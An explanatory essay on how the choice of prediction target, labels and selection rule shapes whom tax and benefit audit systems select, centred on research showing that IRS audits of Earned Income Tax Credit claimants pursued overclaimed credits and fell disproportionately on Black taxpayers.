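# What a Deployed Predictive System Is Actually Optimizing For

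## What a predictive system can be said to optimize for

Tax and benefit agencies receive far more returns and claims than their staff can check, so many use a predictive system to choose which files an official will open. Such a system combines a statistical model, which analysts fit to records of past checks, with a rule. The model gives every file a number, and the rule turns those numbers into a work list. Agencies in the United States, the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom have run systems of this kind and usually describe them by a purpose, such as detecting fraud or paying people the right amount.

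The purpose alone does not determine who gets checked. Developers can't fit a model to "fraud" in the abstract, only to recorded values. Somebody has to choose which column of values to use, and somebody else decides how many files the staff can handle. Each decision can unintentionally move the system away from its purpose, sometimes a long way.

### One file, from purpose to consequence

Imagine a housing benefit claim from a part-time cleaner whose hours change every month.

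The **stated purpose** is what the operator says the system is for. Ministers or senior managers set it, often in a single sentence. The wording matters to the cleaner, who reported last month's hours late, which is an error but hardly fraud. A system for detecting fraud should skip her file, while a system for paying the right amount should flag it, whether the error led to an overpayment or an underpayment.

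Analysts then choose a **target variable**, the measurable quantity that the model will predict. Suppose the agency's database records whether the official found an overpayment above 300 euros in each past check, and the analysts use that yes-or-no field as the target. The system then no longer accounts for intent or underpayments.

A **label** is the recorded value of the target variable for one past case. Two years ago an official checked the cleaner's claim and recorded an overpayment of 450 euros, so that claim is labelled "yes". A more patient official might have discovered that she was entitled to half of that money, and the label would have been "no".

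The **training loss** is a formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the loss over the past cases is as small as the procedure can make it. Data scientists choose the formula or accept their software's default. For a yes-or-no target, the usual loss is smallest when the model predicts the probability of a yes. For an amount in euros, a loss built on squared errors leads the model to predict the average amount, and one built on absolute errors leads it to predict the median. If most files of every kind contain no error, the median is always zero, and a model that predicts medians gives the agency no way to rank the files.

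The **score** is the model's output for a new file. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses X for what the institution knows about a person and Y for the outcome. The score estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a yes given X, or E[Y | X], the expected amount given X. If the cleaner's new claim scores 0.31 and the model is accurate, about 31 in 100 past claims that looked like hers had the label "yes".

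A **selection rule** (a ranking, cutoff, quota or cost limit) determines whether the cleaner's score of 0.31 leads to a check. As Liu and colleagues explain, a cutoff can come from the budget or from weighing false alarms against missed cases, and both are questions for managers. If the unit has staff for 2,000 checks and the 2,000th file scores 0.30, the cleaner is on the list. If the unit loses a few officials, she is off the list, although the model has not changed.

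The next step is the **action**, which could be a letter, a home visit or a stop on payments. Caseworkers often have some discretion in choosing it. The action also affects which prediction is worth making. Liu and colleagues give the example of American courts that use the predicted risk that a defendant will miss a court date both to decide on detention and to assign people to supervised release. For supervised release, it would make sense to predict whom supervision would help, and those need not be the people at highest risk. Similarly, reminding the cleaner to report her hours on time might do more good than investigating her, and the best people to remind are those who would respond.

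The **consequences** come last. The cleaner repays, appeals, or gives up claiming. Whatever the official writes down then goes into the database, where it may become a label for next year's model.

### How people choose the target

Much of the current thinking about the early steps of this chain goes back to two papers. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how people turn a vague goal into something a model can predict, which they call problem formulation. They drew on six months of fieldwork with the data science team of an American e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and a manager there wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The business staff agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance, but few dealers shared their approval decisions, so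 the team turned to credit scores. The team had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as overlapping ranges. The conventional wisdom in the market was that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became predicting which people scored above 500.

The company replaced quality with financeability, then with a dealer's decision, then with a credit score, in what Passi and Barocas call a "chain of proxies". Each substitution was a sensible response to missing data, but nobody decided that the company's goal was to find people with scores above 500. The models did little better than a coin flip near that threshold, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later explained the failure as the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, as though that had been the original goal.

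Passi and Barocas also explain why the choice of target matters for fairness. The target may be unevenly spread across groups, harder to predict for some of them, or less accurately recorded for some, as when arrests stand in for crime. Recording errors are hard to catch because the test data usually contain the same errors as the training data, so the accuracy figures look fine.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) draw on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status. They separate the construct (what one wants to know) from its operationalization (the observable quantities used to measure it), and they trace many of the harms in the fairness literature to a mismatch between the two. For example, many of the models that American health systems use to find the patients with the greatest care needs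 predict the cost of care. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although Black Americans are on average in worse health. Jacobs and Wallach say that validity is a matter of degree, so a benefit agency would ask how closely "overpayment found" matches "wrong payment", and for which claimants the two differ.

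*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) examines how data scientists handle this in practice, drawing on interviews with fifteen of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The interviewees mostly started from the data they had and worked back towards the concept, whereas the textbook order is to define the concept, design a measure and then collect data. They reused targets from earlier projects, combined several outcomes into one, swapped one outcome for another, or adjusted a definition until it seemed good enough. Some predicted an outcome that was easy to obtain and checked it against a better one that they had for only a few cases.

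The participants chose targets using five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a target would require, and how easily it would carry over to other places. They compromised more readily on validity than on predictive performance. One participant would not go ahead with a project below 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney disease because heart disease was hard to predict, even though the kidney outcome was closely related to the model's own inputs. (The project was a demonstration of a method, and the participant would have worried more about this in a clinic.) The study can't show how common any of this is, because its fifteen participants came from the researchers' own networks and none worked in a tax or benefit agency.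 Still, accuracy can be reported as a single number, unlike validity, and this difference probably matters at least as much in a tax office.

People now leave some of these choices to AI. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) reports a randomized trial in which fifty practitioners evaluated a policy with the help of an AI agent. At each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored. On analytical decisions, which included the choice of outcome measure, participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

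Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models write code that targets the right quantity without guidance. The tasks called for predicting how people would fare without a program, but the records included both people who had been through it and people who had not. When the prompt gave no hint of this, code from the newest models targeted the right quantity in 2% of healthcare responses, 23% in child welfare and 78% in employment. When the prompt described in plain language how the program affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, these shares rose to at least 99%. This problem differs from a badly chosen label, but it suggests that an agency should not leave the choice of target to a model given only the column names.

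### Two meanings of "proxy"

In the car loan story, the proxy is a **target proxy**, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the operator wants to know. In discussions of discrimination, "proxy" often means a **trait proxy**, an input that carries information about a trait the system does not use directly, as a postcode may carry information about ethnicity. The complaint that a system "relies on proxies" could refer to either, and the remedies differ. A better label helps with a poor target proxy, while a trait proxy raises the question of whether the model should use that input at all.

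The same column of data can be both a target proxy and a trait proxy. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) discusses an employer who uses past salary to measure an employee's quality. Salary is then a target proxy, and it brings existing pay gaps by sex and race into the definition of quality. If the employer also uses past salary as a model input, salary becomes a trait proxy as well.

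### Selective labels and random audit samples

The cleaner's old claim has a label because somebody checked it, but most claims have no label. Researchers use the term **selective labels** when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed, so the labeled cases are not a random sample of the population. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the problem in the bail system, where courts learn about rearrest only for the defendants they release. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing among the fields where it occurs.

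Good results can hide the problem. One data scientist Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had a model that predicted celiac disease test results quite accurately. The team then realized that doctors had ordered those tests for patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic meant to run the model on everyone who came in. The team found no way around this and dropped the project.

In a benefit agency the effect can reinforce itself. If officials have spent years checking mostly people with irregular hours, the database fills up with those people's errors, the model gives them high scores, and officials check them again. Other claimants may make just as many mistakes without anyone finding out. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but they can't do this for a kind of file that officials never checked. De-Arteaga,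 Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the data include everything that guided the earlier decisions.

The direct remedy is a **random audit sample**, in which the agency picks files at random, whatever their scores, and checks every one. If 400 random checks turn up 40 errors, the error rate in the whole population is about 10%, give or take three percentage points. This takes staff time and causes trouble for people whose files are in order. It also doesn't make the labels more accurate, because an official who overlooks hidden income in a targeted check will overlook it in a random one.

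### Two groups and three rankings

An invented example shows how much can depend on the target and the selection rule. An agency has two groups of files and can check only a fixed number of files, fewer than either group contains.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Files with an error | 40% | 10% |
| Size of each error | 500 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Cost of one check | 20 euros | 400 euros |
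| Expected error per check | 200 euros | 500 euros |
| Expected error minus cost | 180 euros | 100 euros |

An agency that ranks files by the chance of an error checks group A. If it ranks them by the expected amount it checks group B, and if it subtracts the cost of the check it is back to group A. All three rankings fit the stated purpose of finding errors. The third is also sensitive to the cost figures: if a check in group B cost less than 320 euros, B would come out ahead. The type of limit matters too. If the agency had 4,000 euros to spend instead of a fixed number of checks, it could afford 200 checks in A, with an expected 40,000 euros in errors, or 10 checks in B, with an expected 5,000. (The choice between the chance of an error and its amount is also at the center of research on US tax audits.)

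Now suppose that 80% of the people in group A and 20% in group B share a protected trait, such as foreign nationality. The model has no field for nationality. The agency draws 80% of its checks from foreigners if it ranks people by the chance of an error or by the net amount, but 20% if it ranks them by the gross amount, even though the people and their errors are the same. Out of 1,000 checks in group A, 600 find no error, and if errors are equally common among the group's foreigners and citizens, 480 of those 600 fall on foreigners.

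All this assumes that the agency knows the figures in the table. If its officials had only checked group A, it would have no labels for B and would not know that the large errors were there. A random sample of 400 files from B would cost 160,000 euros and should turn up about 200,000 euros in errors, so here the sample would pay for itself, though it often won't where errors are smaller or rarer.

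### The effective objective

A system's **effective objective** is the quantity that best explains whom its model and selection rule together select, whatever the system's stated purpose. In the example, if a cost limit sends every check to group A, the gross amount recovered is not the system's effective objective, even if the agency says it wants to recover as much money as possible and its model predicts amounts.

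For a trained model, "optimizing" is literal. A training procedure reduces the value of a formula, the training loss, and an engineer can check that value at any time. An agency has no such formula. One person chose the label, another set the quota, a third decided years ago what a home visit may cost, and caseworkers have their own habits. Saying that the agency optimizes for small, easy cases means that its selections look much as they would if someone had set out to find such cases. That description can be fair even if nobody at the agency intended this.

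The objective can also be hard to identify, since different objectives may produce the same list. An outsider who sees only that the agency checks group A cannot tell whether it ranks by the chance of an error or by the amount net of cost. A third group on which the two rankings differ would help, and methods for inferring an objective look for such cases. Suppose that in group C 20% of files contain an error of 2,000 euros and a check costs 50 euros. Ranking by the chance of an error still puts A before C, but ranking by net amount puts C first, with 350 euros per check against 180 for A.

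## US tax audits: which kind of unpaid tax the selection pursues

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025) distinguishes between two rival objectives for choosing whom to audit at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. It uses the random audits that the IRS runs alongside its ordinary ones to work out whom the agency would audit if it pursued a different objective. The IRS audits Black taxpayers about three to five times as often as other taxpayers, although it neither asks for anyone's race nor uses it. Much of the explanation is that, among people who claim a benefit for low earners, the agency was looking for one particular kind of unpaid tax.

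According to Stanford's AI research institute, Stanford HAI (2023), the project became possible after President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programs affect racial equity, and Treasury economists began working with a Stanford group on anonymized tax data. The data cover about 148 million returns for 2014, some 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS also showed members of the team how it selects returns, but under its policy it does not let them publish details that taxpayers could exploit.

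### The credit and its audits

Americans work out their own tax each year on a return, and many claim credits that reduce what they owe. If a **refundable credit** exceeds the tax owed, the IRS pays the filer the difference. The **Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)** is a refundable credit for people who work for low or moderate pay. It has become the country's largest cash-based safety net program, providing $64 billion a year to about 31 million households. In 2014 the maximum credit was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more.

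Children therefore matter a lot on an EITC return, and the rules for claiming them are complicated. The taxpayer must be the child's parent, stepparent, grandparent, aunt, uncle or sibling, or have another relationship on a fixed list, and must have lived with the child for more than half the year. If two people qualify for the same child, tie-breaker rules decide who may claim the child. Mistakes are common. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports improper payment rates of 24% in 2020 and 32% in 2022, and notes that many of the errors are honest.

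The IRS conducts 94% of its EITC audits by mail. It sends a letter asking for documents, such as proof that a child lived at the taxpayer's address, and generally disallows the claim if no answer arrives by the deadline. In about two-thirds of cases, the IRS conducts the audit before paying the refund, so the family has to wait for the money. A program called the Dependent Database automatically selects about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, using a combination of fixed rules and risk scores. It uses data from the return and from other government records, including birth records and child custody decisions. No examiner reviews the list of selected returns.

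The random audits are part of the National Research Program. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary EITC audit may cover only one question about one child.

### Estimating race from names and places

Without race in its records, the team had to estimate it, using a method called Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). For a first name F, a surname S and a neighborhood G, the method multiplies four quantities for Black people,

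P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black),

and divides the result by the sum of this product and the matching product for everyone else.

In an invented example, a taxpayer lives in a country where 12% of people are Black. Her first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, her surname is three times as common, and a Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live in her neighborhood. The odds that she is Black start at 12 to 88. Multiplying by 2 × 3 × 4 brings them to 288 to 88, a probability of about 77%. This calculation assumes that name and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found similar results when they used neighborhood alone.

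A second difficulty is that the estimated audit gap depends on how the probabilities are averaged. The team used two estimates that tend to err in opposite directions. The **probabilistic estimate** splits each return between the groups, so the taxpayer above counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, and any audit of her splits the same way. This can hide a real gap. If two neighbors each have a 50% probability of being Black and the IRS audits only the one who is Black, the estimate assigns half an audit to each group and shows no gap.

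The **linear estimate** fits a straight line to audits against taxpayers' estimated probability of being Black, then takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. It can exaggerate the racial gap in audit rates because Black taxpayers with the highest probabilities may also be poorer, and the IRS may audit them more for income-related reasons.

Let Y be 1 for an audited return and 0 otherwise, B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 otherwise, b the estimated probability, and D the true gap. In a large sample the two estimates approach

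- probabilistic: D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
- linear: D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the upper line is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same b. The covariance in the lower line is positive if taxpayers with a higher b face more audits than others of the same race. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

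The team checked the signs by matching tax records to North Carolina's voter register, where most voters have stated their race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For non-claimants, the sign of the lower covariance was unclear, so their upper bound is less secure.

### The size of the gap, and how far to trust it

The probabilistic estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The linear estimate is 1.71% and 0.36%. The gap is therefore between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, and the ratio between 2.9 and 4.7. In the North Carolina records, where race did not have to be estimated, the gap was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after the team weighted the sample to resemble the whole country. Results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 were similar, so the gap was not unique to 2014, but the study does not cover years after 2018.

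In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024) point out that ordinary standard errors ignore the noise in estimating race and can give false confidence about the size or even the direction of a racial gap. When Elzayn and colleagues allow for this noise in one of their checks, the 95% interval is 0.73 to 0.91 points for their lower estimate and 1.17 to 1.46 points for their upper one. Both intervals are wider than before but still well above zero.

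Bias is the more serious worry. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) used tax data joined to records of race and found that BIFSG overstates the chance that people who are not White are White, and so understates racial differences in the EITC. That result concerns the credit, not audits, but this kind of error would be more likely to shrink a racial gap than to create one. When Elzayn and colleagues recalibrated their probabilities with the North Carolina data, the range of the overall gap widened to roughly 0.74 to 1.62 points. They also cite a 2024 working paper by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson that confirmed the audit gap in a matched national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidized apartments.

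The IRS accepts the broad finding. Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher and one of the study's authors, told a conference in 2023 that he and three IRS colleagues had "basically replicated the headline finding", according to Shaw, in *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford’s Study*. Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported it, but stressed the "substantial uncertainty" of any estimate by race. A later letter, *Commissioner Werfel Letter on Audit Disparity Issues*, described the general findings as validated by internal work at the IRS and the Treasury. These confirmations are not fully independent, but neither agency had much reason to confirm an embarrassing result.

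### A gap among people claiming the same credit

The IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers (1.45% against 0.31%), and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. This explains some of the racial gap in audit rates, though several writers had supposed before the study that it explained the whole gap. Among EITC claimants, the gap is wider than it is overall, at about 1.95 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 points among everyone else. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits, as The Washington Times (2023) reported from the working paper. The gap is largest among unmarried men who claim dependents, where the audit rate for Black men is over four points higher than for other men.

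The share of the national gap that comes from unequal audit rates among EITC claimants depends on how it is calculated. Elzayn and colleagues put it at 70 to 73% by their preferred method, but equally legitimate choices of reference group give figures from 32 to 83%. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* cites a preliminary analysis by Hertz and others that supports a more even split, in which auditing Black and non-Black claimants at equal rates would narrow the gap by as much as auditing claimants and non-claimants at equal rates. The number of EITC audits therefore matters as well as how the IRS selects them, but only the selection can explain a gap among people who all claim the credit.

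Differences in **underreporting** (the correct tax minus the tax on the return, whether or not the error was deliberate) cannot fully explain why Black claimants are audited more often, so some other feature of the selection must contribute. The random audits show that Black claimants do tend to underreport by larger amounts. The team used these audits to estimate how common each level of underreporting is in each group, and the ordinary audits to see how often each level appears among people the IRS selected. Combining the two gives the chance of an audit at each level. Black claimants faced a higher chance than non-Black claimants at every level, including zero.

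### Four ways to choose the same number of returns

Elzayn and colleagues then treated the EITC claimants in the random sample, whose true errors they knew, as the whole population. They ranked these returns in four ways and, for each ranking, simulated auditing from the top down until they reached 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate.

Two of the rankings use an **oracle**, an imaginary selection rule based on the true outcome of every case. One oracle ranks returns by total underreporting, and the other by **credit overclaims**, the part of underreporting that comes from claiming too much of the EITC or of two other refundable credits, one for children and one for students. No agency could use an oracle, but these rankings show what each goal would lead to if prediction were perfect.

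The other two rankings use predictions instead of the true values. For each target, the team trained a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees. Its inputs were largely those available to the IRS, such as wages, deductions and warning flags about dependents, and did not include race, sex, age or location. Each return's prediction came from a model trained on other returns.

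| How the rule ranks EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| True total underreporting (oracle) | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| True credit overclaims (oracle) | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |

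All the rates in the table are probabilistic estimates. With the linear estimate the gaps are larger, but they keep their signs.

Changing the target reverses the racial gap in audit rates. If the IRS had perfect knowledge and audited the claimants with the largest total underreporting, it would audit Black claimants at less than half the rate of others. If it instead audited those with the largest credit overclaims, it would audit Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others. The population, the number of audits and the kind of model are the same throughout. Imperfect prediction cannot be the main cause, since the relative audit rate for Black claimants is even lower when the IRS selects on predicted total underreporting than when it has perfect knowledge of it.

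### Children and hidden business income

The reversal comes from the kinds of mistakes that each ranking puts first. Consider two invented taxpayers who each claim three children. The first is an unmarried man who lives with his partner and helps support her three children. They are not related to him, so the rules don't let him claim them. His EITC claim is therefore wrong, but he can overclaim at most $6,143. The second is a roofer whose business made $120,000 and who reported $15,000. He has no right to the EITC either, and he also owes tax on the $105,000 he left out. A ranking by credit overclaims may put the two men close together, but a ranking by total underreporting puts the roofer far ahead, because the credit is capped and the amount of income a person can hide is not.

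The returns that each rule selects show the same contrast.

| Among the selected returns | True total | Predicted total | True overclaims | Predicted overclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent wrongly claimed | 27% | 4% | 80% | 33% |
| Business income underreported | 86% | 84% | 27% | 31% |
| Average underreporting | $22,578 | $10,164 | $9,595 | $5,952 |
| Average credit overclaim | $3,909 | $2,174 | $8,191 | $5,144 |

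Both kinds of error vary by race among EITC claimants. Random audits found a wrongly claimed dependent on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Underreported business income was almost equally common in the two groups, at 16% and 18%, but non-Black claimants were about twice as likely as Black claimants to be among the tenth of business underreporters who underreported the most, and about four times as likely to be in the top hundredth. With an audit rate of 1.45%, selection depends on the largest cases, and Black claimants can be scarce among these even though they tend to underreport more.

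Elzayn and colleagues did not set out to explain why errors in claiming children vary by race, but they point to lower marriage rates among Black Americans and rules that prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Congress wrote those rules, but it did not tell the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. Federal law requires the IRS to measure improper payments, which requires some random audits of EITC returns, but it lets the agency decide how many ordinary EITC audits to conduct.

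The high audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration kept the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement. A law article, *Do Black Taxpayers Matter* (2024), places such practices in a longer history, drawing on critical race theory and Michel Foucault and comparing tax enforcement with racial inequities in criminal justice. It argues that EITC audits are otherwise inexplicable. The simulations explain much about which claimants the IRS selects but little about why a government would police this credit so heavily, and the historical argument may help more with that question.

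### Which objective the IRS had

A simulation can show what would follow from an objective, but not whether the agency had that objective. Elzayn and colleagues conclude from three pieces of evidence that the IRS was pursuing overclaimed credits.

One piece of evidence is the IRS's public description of its main tool, the Dependent Database. A 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the tool's purpose as finding taxpayers who don't qualify for refundable credits. This is weak evidence on its own because it is only a stated purpose.

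Ranking by predicted overclaims produces a racial gap of 1.75 points, close to the actual 1.96, while both rules based on total underreporting produce gaps in the opposite direction. This is strong evidence that the selection does not pursue total underreporting, but weaker evidence that it pursues overclaims, since two quite different lists of people can have the same racial makeup.

The most direct evidence comes from individual returns. The team applied simplified versions of both prediction models to 2014 EITC claimants, sorted the returns by each prediction, and checked how often the IRS had audited each group. Audits were strongly associated with predicted overclaims and much less with predicted total underreporting. Where the two predictions rank claimants differently, the IRS's choices mostly follow predicted overclaims.

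The commissioner's 2023 letter fits this reading. Werfel listed "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims" among the changes under study, which implies that overclaims were the existing focus. Shaw describes a slightly different priority, keeping down the share of audits that find nothing wrong. That aim would not favor either target, because about 90% of the returns on either predicted list contain some underreporting.

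The IRS model remains confidential, which limits what outsiders can verify. The researchers saw the training data and nearly all the inputs for EITC audits, but their published evidence comes from models they built themselves. The effective objective they infer also summarizes several programs with different rules. It best fits the Dependent Database, the program that accounts for 78.5% of the gap among EITC claimants.

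### Whether the real objective was cheap audits

An alternative explanation is that the IRS may want to collect as much money as it can per hour of staff time, and questions about children are cheap to audit. Auditing an EITC return with more than $25,000 in gross business receipts costs an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for any other EITC return. There is some support for this explanation in an estimate, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that the IRS collects about as much per hour of auditing from EITC claimants as from people with incomes between $5 million and $10 million.

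Predicting total underreporting instead of overclaims would raise the share of selected returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Based on the agency's ordinary costs, auditing the selected returns would take an estimated $134 million a year instead of $13 million, and detected underreporting would rise from about $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion.

Although Hertz co-wrote the study, he doubts that this would work in practice. Shaw reports his objection that the revenue estimates hold only if every audit is as thorough as a random one, which takes about 18 hours, while most EITC audits take an hour and a half. He therefore called copying the simulated rule straight into operations "not a feasible trajectory". At 18 hours per audit, the same staff hours would cover only a twelfth as many audits.

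The study's appendix repeats the calculation with the costs of random audits, which answers part of this objection. The annual cost then rises from $113 million to $408 million, still far less than the additional $1.8 billion in detected underreporting. But the IRS would have to find and train the examiners first. By these figures, audits from the overclaim list detect about $20 of underreporting for each dollar of audit cost, compared with $10 for the other list. These averages somewhat overstate the overclaim list's advantage, because an agency short of staff could audit only the top of the other list, where the largest sums should be. Detected underreporting also differs from money collected, since the estimates leave out appeals and unpaid debts. Elzayn and colleagues accept that, in the short run, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns.

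Two further simulations give better evidence of the agency's effective objective. In one, the team subtracted the expected cost of each audit before ranking the returns, and the racial pattern hardly changed. In the other, it held the share of audits going to returns with substantial business income at its actual level, so no rule could select more of these returns, which are expensive to audit. Ranking by total underreporting then selected more Black claimants than before, but still fewer than the overclaim rules or the IRS did. Audit cost therefore explains part of the pattern, but a preference for overclaims remains even when the mix of cheap and expensive audits is fixed.

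These costs also include only what the agency spends. A mail audit takes the taxpayer about 30 hours, according to an IRS study that Elzayn and colleagues use. Audits cost the agency least when the taxpayer never replies and the IRS cancels the credit. Failing to reply doesn't show that someone was ineligible, and it is more common among Black taxpayers. If an agency labels every cancelled credit a detected error, these audits will look more accurate than they are.

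### The part of the gap that the objective leaves over

A perfect search for credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 points among EITC claimants, but the actual gap was 1.96. A different objective can't account for the remaining 0.88 points. Some of it probably comes from prediction errors that affect the two groups unequally.

The simulated overclaim rule, with its gap of 1.75 points, allows a closer look. Call a selection a false positive if the prediction rule picks a return that the oracle would have passed over, and a false negative if it misses one that the oracle would have picked. The team shows that the gap under the prediction rule equals

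(1 − c)(π_B − π_N) + c(ν_N − ν_B) + D(1 − ν_B − π_B)

where π is the false positive rate and ν the false negative rate for Black (B) and non-Black (N) claimants, c is the share of non-Black claimants that the oracle picks, and D is the oracle's own gap. The false positive rates are 2.24% for Black claimants and 0.89% for others, and the false negative rates are 72% and 82%. With these values the three terms come to about 1.33, 0.13 and 0.28 points.

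Most of the gap under this rule therefore comes from the uneven false positives. The oracle's own gap contributes little because the model misses most of the returns on the oracle's list. A false positive may be a return with a sizable overclaim that falls just short of that list, so the rule does not necessarily select mainly innocent people. Since Black claimants overclaim credits more often, some unevenness would arise even with a model that treated both groups alike.

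The IRS's own risk measure, the Dependent Database, shows a similar pattern. It flags returns on which a child may not meet the residency or relationship test, and the team compared these flags with the results of random audits. Among claimants whose children qualified, it wrongly flagged about 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others. Among those whose children did not qualify, it missed 76% of Black claimants and 84% of others. Both differences tend to increase audits of Black taxpayers relative to others.

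Birth records may contribute to the problem, because the IRS uses them to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child. The father's Social Security number is missing for 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% of those on other claimants' returns. The mother's is missing about equally often for the two groups (15% and 16%). A father missing from the records is less likely to appear eligible, even if his child lives with him. This would help explain the very high audit rates of unmarried Black men with dependents, though the team was not allowed to disclose how much weight the IRS gives these records.

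Tax preparers might also explain the gap. Elzayn and colleagues found that it stays the same after adjusting for whether claimants prepared their own returns. But that adjustment doesn't separate careful preparers from dishonest ones, and Werfel reports early evidence that unscrupulous preparers do a disproportionate share of their business in minority communities. Adjusting for income, family type and use of a preparer together lowers the gap only from 1.96 to 1.42 points.

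Elzayn and colleagues also tried changing the model while keeping its target. Of the twenty most important inputs to the overclaim model, six were distributed very differently by race. They removed those six, retrained the model and ran the selection again at the actual audit rate. The new model performed about as well as the old one, with a substantially smaller racial gap. Because this was their model and not the IRS's, the same six inputs may not be the right ones for the IRS to drop. But the result suggests that the IRS could have kept looking for overclaimed credits while auditing fewer Black taxpayers.

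## US tax audits: predicting the chance or the amount, and what the IRS changed

Besides choosing between overclaimed credits and total unpaid tax, an agency has to decide whether its model should predict if a return contains an error (**classification**) or how large the error is (**regression**). *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on American tax returns and found that the choice greatly affects whether audits fall on middle earners or on the rich. The study compares taxpayers by income, not race. Several writers later used the same distinction to explain the racial gap in audits, but it explains that gap much less well.

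### Audits and errors by income

**Vertical equity** means taking proper account of relevant differences between people, such as income. For audits, Black and colleagues take it to mean roughly that the audit rate should rise with income, because misreporting does. In the IRS's random audits from 2010 to 2014, the share of returns that understated tax by more than $200 rose fairly steadily with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth. In its ordinary audits, however, the IRS after 2010 audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than any of the income tenths above them. Budget cuts had reduced audits most at the top of the income range, where the rate for incomes between $1 million and $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

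The team trained its models on three-quarters of the roughly 72,000 random audits and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked the returns, and the simulated agency audited the top 0.644%. That was the average audit rate in those years, or about 1,125,000 returns a year nationwide. One classifier, linear discriminant analysis, is a simple method close to what the IRS has historically used. The team also trained two random forests, which can pick up more complicated patterns, one to predict the chance of an error and the other to predict the amount.

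| How the rule ranks returns | Tax found per year | Audits that find nothing | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| True amount (oracle) | $29.4 billion | 0% | $330 million |
| Chance of an error, simple model | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $210 million |
| Chance of an error, random forest | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| Predicted amount, random forest | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $500 million |

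("Nothing" here includes errors of $200 or less.)

The random forest classifier predicts very accurately whether an audit will find unpaid tax, and only 3.5% of the audits it selects find none. But those audits find half as much tax as the simple model's, and none are of people in the top fifth of the income distribution. Audits selected by a random forest that predicts the amount find more than three times as much tax as the classifier's. Its audit rates also rise almost steadily with income, much as the oracle's do.

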